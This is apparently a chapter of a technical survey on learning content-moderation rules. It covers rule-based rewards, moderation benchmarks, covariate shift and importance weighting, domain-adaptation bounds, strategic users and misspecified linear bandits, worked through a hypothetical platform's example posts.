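OpenAI researchers had already separated the judgment of individual rules from the way the rules combine. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted a chatbot to refuse unsafe requests politely without refusing harmless ones. They broke their policy into yes/no propositions about a response, for example that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user. A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The response's score is

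w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N,

where each φ is one of these probabilities, or a combination of several, and each w is a fitted weight. During training, the chatbot receives this score plus a separate reward for helpfulness.

The same method would settle the conflict in the platform's policy. If the software scores a threat as 1, a quotation as −1 and a home address as 2, and removes posts that total at least 1, its decisions match the target on every combination of features. Anyone can see from the weights why a quoted threat, which scores 0, stays up and a quoted address, which scores 1, comes down.

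Mu and colleagues fitted their weights to artificial responses that they could rank using the policy alone. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, one response was an ideal refusal, two were refusals with flaws such as a judgmental tone, and one contained the forbidden content. The researchers tuned the grader's instructions using only 518 hand-labelled responses. The trained chatbot scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with not refusing harmless requests, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback and 95.8 for training for helpfulness alone.

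Even with fixed weights, the result still depends on which model judges the propositions. The largest model judged 93.6% of them correctly, the second largest 74.8%, and the smallest less than half.

Other systems put the policy in the classifier's prompt instead. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) describes examples such as Llama Guard, whose prompt includes a list of safety categories, and "policy-as-prompt" systems, which take a whole policy in ordinary language. OpenAI's rules affect the chatbot through training, so a new policy requires retraining. A policy-conditioned classifier takes the policy as input each time it labels a post, so a company can change the policy by editing the text. But the company gives up the explicit weights, and the model again determines how the rules combine. Every edit also creates a new hypothesis, so a guarantee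 from testing the old text doesn't apply to the new one.

### Tests with changing rules

*Case as Judge* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 50,000 RedNote posts about antagonism between men and women. Twenty expert moderators labelled the posts. A revision of the policy then changed the labels of 10,000 of them. A classifier that matched the old policy perfectly would therefore have an error of 20% under the new one.

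Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested more than 20 language models on 2,000 texts under four sets of rules, written for news comments, esports chat, shopping reviews and a coding forum. Each set allows anything it doesn't forbid. The shopping rules forbid all insults, while the esports rules forbid only gender insults and some kinds of hate and discrimination. GPT-4.1's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that models react to offensive words even when the rules allow them.

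The fall in precision is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the esports rules forbid less and so fewer texts violate them. Suppose a model catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of other texts. Its precision is 0.73 if 40% of texts break the rules but 0.50 if only 20% do, even though it applies the rules equally well in both cases. A more informative comparison would be the share of allowed texts that the model wrongly flags under each set of rules.

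The labels can also be wrong. Three language models produced them, and human experts decided only the cases where all three gave different answers. If two of the models made the same mistake about a rule, that mistake was recorded as the correct answer.

In another part of the benchmark, models must find every violation in a text, and they have trouble with rare kinds of harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 when every violation counted equally, but only 0.54 when each category counted equally. As with the platform's K2 posts, the overall score can be high even when performance on a rare category is poor.

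### Tests with interacting rules

In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models understand how rules affect one another. They split the public policies of large platforms into 93 elementary rules and identified 92 relations between them. One rule may override another, for instance when a ban on violent images has an exception for raising awareness. A rule may also be a condition for another to apply, or change the threshold at which the other applies. Some rules are independent. The benchmark has 2,166 cases, each with an image and a text.

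Ten models took four kinds of test. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and the experts' scores come from a subset of the test items:

| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Identify which rules a case meets | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Identify how the rules are related | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Recognise whether there is enough information to decide | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Decide one case correctly under every context supplied | 35.4 | 84.2 |

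Models that could recognise harmful content didn't necessarily understand the rules. LLaVAGuard-7B, which was trained for safety classification, had the highest score on rules about visible content but scored only 4.7 on relations. Making the structure explicit wasn't enough either. When Lu and colleagues gave models the elementary rules and their relations before asking whether a case had enough information, scores changed by between −3.8 and +5.5 points.

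That task has only 92 relations to identify, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap of about 22 points between the models and the experts is too large to dismiss. The strongest models tested were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models may do better.

### Adding past decisions to the text

Past decisions can show how a company resolves conflicts that its policy leaves open. For example, one labelled K3 post shows that a quoted threat stays up. Mazzoni and Failla tested whether such decisions help Jev and Laya, two models that read ordinary text but return only a choice or a score. They gave each model the written rules, with or without the five most similar past decisions, and asked it which rule was violated, if any. The datasets were PluRule, which contains Reddit comments and the rules of their communities, and HateModerate, which uses 41 hate-speech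 policies from Facebook. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers.

| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and past decisions | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PluRule, six largest communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| PluRule, standard test set | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| HateModerate | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Half the PluRule comments break no rule, so always answering "no violation" scores 50%. On the standard test set, Jev scored below 50% with the rules alone and only slightly above 50% with past decisions. On HateModerate, its accuracy rose by 22 points.

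Mazzoni and Failla also tested the reverse, adding the written rules to the past decisions. In this comparison, the model could choose only "no violation" or a rule that appeared among the five decisions. Adding the written rules changed Jev's accuracy from 72.5% to 71.1% in the six large communities, from 58.3% to 58.2% on the standard PluRule test, and from 50.9% to 50.8% on HateModerate. Once Jev had similar cases and the names of the rules, the full wording didn't improve its accuracy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) also compares written instructions with example decisions, using posts from Bluesky.

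A company that uses past decisions in this way has to count them as part of the hypothesis, along with the text and the model. Mazzoni and Failla warn that such decisions may reproduce old inconsistencies and biases. If a moderator once removed a quoted threat by mistake, the model may repeat the mistake on similar posts. Each new decision added can also change how the model labels later posts, even if the policy and the model stay the same.

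## Keeping the guarantee when the population changes

The bounds on true error all assume that future posts come from the same population as the labelled ones. The mix of posts can change after the company starts using its software. Suppose a harassment campaign raises the share of K2 posts from 3% to 15%, and the share of K5 posts falls from 80% to 68%. The moderators label each kind as before.

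| Rule | Error on the old mix | Error on the new mix |
|---|---|---|
| v and a and not q | 3% | 15% |
| d | 6% | 6% |
| never harmful | 9% | 21% |
| (v and a and not q) or d | 0% | 0% |

The company's rule now makes five times as many mistakes, and the best conjunction is "d". The pair in the last row is right about all five kinds of post, so it stays right whatever their shares are. Every conjunction gets at least one kind wrong, so which conjunction is best depends on the shares. "d" becomes the best as soon as K2 posts outnumber K1 posts.

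The agnostic guarantee from the old population still holds, but only for that population. With 2,900 old labels, the company could be confident that its rule was within 2 points of the best conjunction, but on the new mix the rule is 9 points worse than the best conjunction for that mix.

### How far the error can grow

In a covariate shift like this one, the frequencies of feature combinations change, but the probability that a post with given features is harmful does not. A revised moderation policy is a different problem because it changes the labels. A post's density ratio is the frequency of its features in the new population divided by their frequency in the old one. The ratio is 5 for K2 posts, 0.85 for K5 posts and 1 for the rest.

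If the largest ratio is C, a rule's error can grow by at most a factor of C, since each of its mistakes becomes at most C times as common. The company's rule reaches this limit because all its mistakes are on K2 posts.

When the class contains a correct rule, more labels can make up for the factor C. The bound for consistent rules needed 371 labels to limit the error to 2%, and that limit could become 10% on the new mix. With about 1,850 labels from the old mix, the limit on the new mix is 2% again. When no rule in the class is correct, C also multiplies L*, and more labels can't reduce that term.

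If a new kind of post appears, C is infinite. For example, only two of the four best conjunctions would flag a threat that includes the victim's address, and the old labels give no reason to prefer those two.

### Amplified misspecification

In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) ask whether a learner can avoid multiplying the misspecification by C. They study predictors that output a number, such as the probability that a post is harmful, and measure error as the squared distance from the true probability. They assume that some predictor in the class is within κ of the truth on every post, so its squared error is at most κ² on any population. They prove that even with unlimited data, ERM can choose a predictor whose squared error on the new population is almost Cκ².

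Their counterexample needs only two predictors. Suppose every post has a 50% chance of being harmful, and 4% of posts are about football. In the new population, all posts are about football, so C is 25.

| Predicted probability of harm | Squared error, old population | Squared error, new population |
|---|---|---|
| 55% for every post | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 74% for football posts, 50% for others | 0.0023 | 0.0576 |

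ERM picks the second predictor because its error is slightly lower on the old population. On the new population, its error is 23 times that of the first predictor. Averaging the two predictors doesn't solve the problem, because the error of the best average also grows with C.

Amortila and colleagues propose disagreement-based regression, which compares each pair of predictors only on posts where the two differ by at least a set threshold. They set the threshold at 3κ. The method returns the predictor whose worst comparison is least bad. In the example, κ is 5 points, so the threshold is 15. The two predictors differ by 19 points on football posts and by 5 on the others, so the method compares them only on football posts and returns the first predictor.

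The threshold works because a predictor that differs by more than 2κ from one within κ of the truth must be further from the truth. A predictor that is within κ of the truth everywhere therefore loses no comparison, apart from sampling error. At points where the winner differs from this predictor by less than 3κ, the winner is within 4κ of the truth. The resulting bound on the new population is 17κ² plus a term of order C ln(|H|/δ)/n, where |H| is the number of predictors.

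In the new bound, C multiplies only the part that shrinks with more data. With unlimited data, however, ERM's error is at most Cκ², so the new bound is an improvement only when C is above 17, and on the platform C is 5. The method needs no information about the new population. But the theorem assumes a finite class and a bounded density ratio, and Amortila and colleagues say the method doesn't appear to be computationally tractable.

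The assumption about κ is also strong. For predictors that give one probability to the posts a conjunction flags and another to the rest, κ is 50 points, as in Zhu and Nowak's theorem on abstention. This makes a bound of 17κ² useless. If a predictor is close to the truth only on average over the old population, no learner that must return a member of the class can always avoid the factor C.

### Weighting the old labels

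A company that has unlabelled posts from the new population can estimate the density ratios and correct for them. In 2000, Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed multiplying the loss on each training example by its density ratio, a method known as importance weighting. It relies on an identity that holds under covariate shift for any quantity g that depends on a post and its label:

average of g over the new population = average of (density ratio × g) over the old population.

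With these weights, a mistake on a K2 post counts five times. On the old posts, "v and a and not q" then has a weighted error of 15% and "d" has 6%, so weighted ERM picks "d".

Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, point out that covariate shift is serious when the model is misspecified. If the class contains the truth, the same predictor is best on both populations, and an unweighted fit approaches it with enough data. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, prove that flexible regression methods, whose approximation error shrinks as the sample grows, also need no weights if very large density ratios are rare enough. In their simulations, the unweighted fit sometimes beat the weighted one even when the weights used the true ratios.

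For a misspecified class, weighting identifies the best rule for the new population only if the labels depend on the recorded features in the same way as before. If the software doesn't record home addresses, it can't tell K2 posts from K5 posts, which together make up 83% of the platform's posts both before and after the campaign. Every density ratio is 1, so weighting changes nothing. But the share of harmful posts in this group rises from 3.6% to 18%, and the rule's error rises from 3% to 15%.

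Large weights also make the result depend on a few examples. Suppose K2 posts had made up only 0.1% of the old platform, so their density ratio is 150. A sample of 1,000 old posts contains one K2 post on average. If it contains none, which happens 37% of the time, the old rule's weighted error is zero. It is 15% with one K2 post and 30% with two. The average over many samples is the correct 15%, but the company has only one sample. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 weighted labels are about as informative as 43 labels from the new population.

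One compromise is to raise each density ratio to a power between 0 and 1, which brings large weights closer to 1. With the ratio of 5, weighted ERM switches to "d" only if the power is above 0.43, because a K2 post needs a weight above 2. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a linear model for each of several powers and average the fits. If the linear model is misspecified, their average predicts about as well in large samples as the best possible average of those fits. The average moves towards the unweighted fit if the model is correct. The company couldn't use this method directly if it needs a conjunction, because an average of conjunctions generally isn't a conjunction.

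*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) reduces the variance in another way, by computing the weights from a summary of the features that keeps what matters for the label. On the platform, the time of posting could produce very large ratios without affecting any label, so a suitable summary would leave it out. The paper proves that such weights can lower the expected error in large samples even when the predictor class is misspecified, if the summary is suitable and the ratios are known.

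In practice the company has to estimate the ratios. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) does this for ratios that have no upper limit. Kato and colleagues reduce the effect of estimation errors by adding a second, more flexible predictor. They use it to label the new posts, then use the weighted old labels to correct its mistakes. With enough data, this method finds the best member of the original class if either the estimated ratios or the flexible predictor is right. If the flexible predictor is right, the company could use it directly, unless moderators need a rule they can read.

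### A bound that compares two populations

Another approach, which Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and colleagues began in 2006, doesn't assume that the labels stay the same. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a standard form of the resulting bound. For any classifier h,

new error of h ≤ old error of h + joint error + discrepancy.

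The joint error is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single rule in the class achieves. On the platform, it is 12%, because "d" errs on 6% of each population. The discrepancy is the largest increase, from old posts to new ones, in how often h disagrees with any rule in the class. When h is "v and a and not q", the discrepancy is also 12 points, because h disagrees with "d" on 9% of old posts and 21% of new ones.

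The bound on the company's rule is therefore 3 + 12 + 12 = 27%, while its actual error is 15%. For "d", the bound is 30% and the actual error is 6%. If the company chose the rule with the lower bound, it would keep its own rule, even though "d" has the lower actual error.

It also can't calculate the bound without new labels, because old labels and unlabelled new posts are enough to estimate the old error and the discrepancy, but not the joint error. If the moderators had decided that K2 posts were now acceptable, the new posts would look the same, but the joint error would be 3% instead of 12%. Stavropoulos notes that the joint error is unavoidable in the worst case, and that choosing weights to make the other two terms small can increase the joint error by an arbitrary amount.

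Stavropoulos removes the old error from the bound by choosing h differently. For any rule f in the class, h can be wrong on a new post only if it disagrees with f or f is wrong there. The new error of h is therefore at most its disagreement with f on new posts plus the new error of f. If, for every f, this disagreement is at most the old error of f plus s, then the new error of h is at most s plus the joint error. Computing s requires no new labels.

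On the platform, the smallest possible s is 6 points. A classifier can achieve this by flagging every K1 post, a random 60% of K2 posts and nothing else. The bound on its new error is 18%, and its actual error is 6%. This classifier isn't a conjunction, and it may treat two identical posts differently.

Some learners may also refuse to return a classifier when they can't certify that it will work on the new population, but they must return one if the two populations are the same. In the standard version, the guarantee is then only 3L* + ε, which is too weak to be useful on the original platform. Stavropoulos's version requires s to be small and is at least as hard as ordinary agnostic learning. For halfspaces, he proves a lower bound on the running time of a broad family of algorithms, with an exponent that grows like 1/ε.

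### Fresh labels and errors by kind

With new labels, the company doesn't have to assume anything about how the two populations are related. The number of labels it needs depends on what it wants to do with them. To detect the change, it could label 100 random posts and raise an alarm if the rule is wrong on eight or more. The chance of an alarm is about 1% on the old mix and about 99% on the new mix. If the company repeats the check every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 43%, so it should confirm any alarm with a second sample.

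If the company has kept "d" as an alternative, the same 100 labels are also enough to pick it over the old rule with about 97% probability. Learning a conjunction from scratch takes many more labels. When L* is 6%, the ERM bound shows that 5,200 new labels are enough to keep the excess error within 2 points with 95% confidence.

Random samples contain few posts of rare kinds, but a rare kind can suddenly become common. The company can instead measure the error on each kind separately. Its rule is wrong about every K2 post and no others, so on any mix of the five kinds its error equals the share of K2 posts. The company could have known this before the campaign, when the overall error was only 3%. It can track the error by counting K2 posts, without labelling them again.

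Measuring error separately on each kind of post can also give a guarantee that holds for every mix of kinds. Suppose the company tests "(v and a and not q) or d" on 50 random posts of each kind and finds no mistakes. With 95% confidence, the formula's error is at most 8.8% on each of the five kinds, and therefore on any mix of them. No conjunction could pass this test, because every conjunction is wrong about all K1, all K2 or all K5 posts. The guarantee requires that the listed kinds cover all future posts, and it fails if the posts or labels within a kind change.

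*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes two recent methods that try to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. Prinster and colleagues (2025) use a statistical test that adapts to mild covariate shifts but reacts to harmful ones. Amoukou and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate where the first one makes mistakes and monitor its estimates over time, which requires no new labels. Their method could work on the platform if the second model has learned that the rule fails on K2 posts. But if the software doesn't record addresses, the features look the same before and after the campaign, and only new labels can reveal the problem.

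### People who adapt to the rule

The campaign changed the mix of posts independently of the company's rule, but a rule can also change the mix, because people whose posts it removes may start posting something else. Suppose K2 posts replace two-thirds of the K1 posts. K1 posts then make up 2% of the platform and K2 posts 7%, so the error of "v and a and not q" rises to 7%. If the company switches to "d", people have a reason to switch back to K1 posts. Every conjunction that leaves K5 posts alone misses at least one of the two kinds of harm, so repeatedly choosing the best conjunction for the latest mix may never lead to a stable rule. The correct pair misses no harmful kind among the five.

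Ahmadi and colleagues model this response as a game. The platform publishes a filter, and each user then decides how far to alter a post to follow a harmful trend. Following the trend brings visibility, but users otherwise prefer to alter their posts as little as possible, and a removed post gets no visibility. If the filter would remove the version a user would otherwise choose, the user may go only as far as the filter allows. Posts then collect near the filter's boundary, even if few training posts were there.

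In this model, the company can still learn from unaltered posts, because it can calculate how users would respond to each filter. With enough examples, its estimates of how much alteration a filter prevents and what share of posts it would block are within ε of their true values, for every filter in the class at once. The number of examples needed grows like 1/ε², as in ordinary agnostic learning. Ahmadi and colleagues optimise these two quantities instead of accuracy, since they assume no true labels. Their guarantee depends on knowing the trend and the users' costs, so it could fail if users respond differently.

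### Learners that choose their own data

The company's rule can also affect which labels the company receives. If moderators review only the posts that the software flags, then under the rule "v and a and not q" they see only K1 posts and confirm every decision. The company records no mistakes before or during the campaign, although the true error rises from 3% to 15%. CAL had a similar problem because it stopped requesting labels for posts on which its remaining rules agreed.

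Bandit problems are a simple model of such learning. In each round, the learner chooses an action and sees only that action's reward. For example, the software might choose which post to send to a moderator and receive a reward if the post is harmful. In a linear bandit, the learner assumes that each action's expected reward is a weighted sum of the action's d features. Regret is the total reward the learner loses compared with always choosing the best action.

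*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) proves that a single action that departs from the linear model can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds T. Such a problem exists for every algorithm whose regret has the optimal order d√T, ignoring logarithms, whenever rewards are exactly linear. To keep its regret low on a linear problem, the algorithm must try some poor-looking actions only a few times. If one of these is the best action, the algorithm will probably not try it often enough to detect this.

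In that proof the exception may be large. If every reward is within κ of a linear function, the loss per round can still be about √d times κ. Amortila and colleagues explain this, citing work from 2019 and 2020 by Du and colleagues, Van Roy and Dong, and Lattimore and colleagues. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) includes a lower bound of this kind on regret.

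*Parallelizing Contextual Bandits* (2021) adapts the construction by Lattimore and colleagues. One action has a reward of Δ and all others have zero. With many features, there can be far more actions than features even though the feature vectors of any two actions are nearly at right angles. A linear function that gives the good action its correct reward then gives every other action a value close to zero. For m actions, these values can all be within κ of zero even when Δ is as large as

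κ√((d − 1)/(8 ln m)).

With a million actions, Δ is 3κ for 1,000 features and 9.5κ for 10,000. If the rewards were exactly linear and free of noise, the learner could find all the weights by trying one action per feature. Here every action except the good one gives zero reward, so the learner needs about half a million attempts on average to find the good action.

The learner can therefore remove the loss, but only after trying a large share of the actions. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) gives the same limit in terms of the gap between the best action and the next best. Once κ exceeds the gap divided by √d, up to logarithmic factors, a learner can't exploit the linear model efficiently.

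Amortila and colleagues avoid the factor √d when a fixed data distribution covers everything the learner might choose to do, up to a moderate density ratio. They use disagreement-based regression to decide which predictors remain plausible, and misspecification then adds a loss of order κ per decision. In the example with a million actions, the density ratio would be about a million, so the result doesn't remove the need for a long search.

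A learner that knows an upper limit on κ can widen its confidence intervals to allow for it. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) finds that, without such a limit, knowing the model is wrong is effectively no better than knowing nothing about how the rewards are related. A company that reviews only flagged posts can't get this limit from its own records, because they contain no labels for the posts its rule lets through. It would have to send some of those posts to the moderators too.
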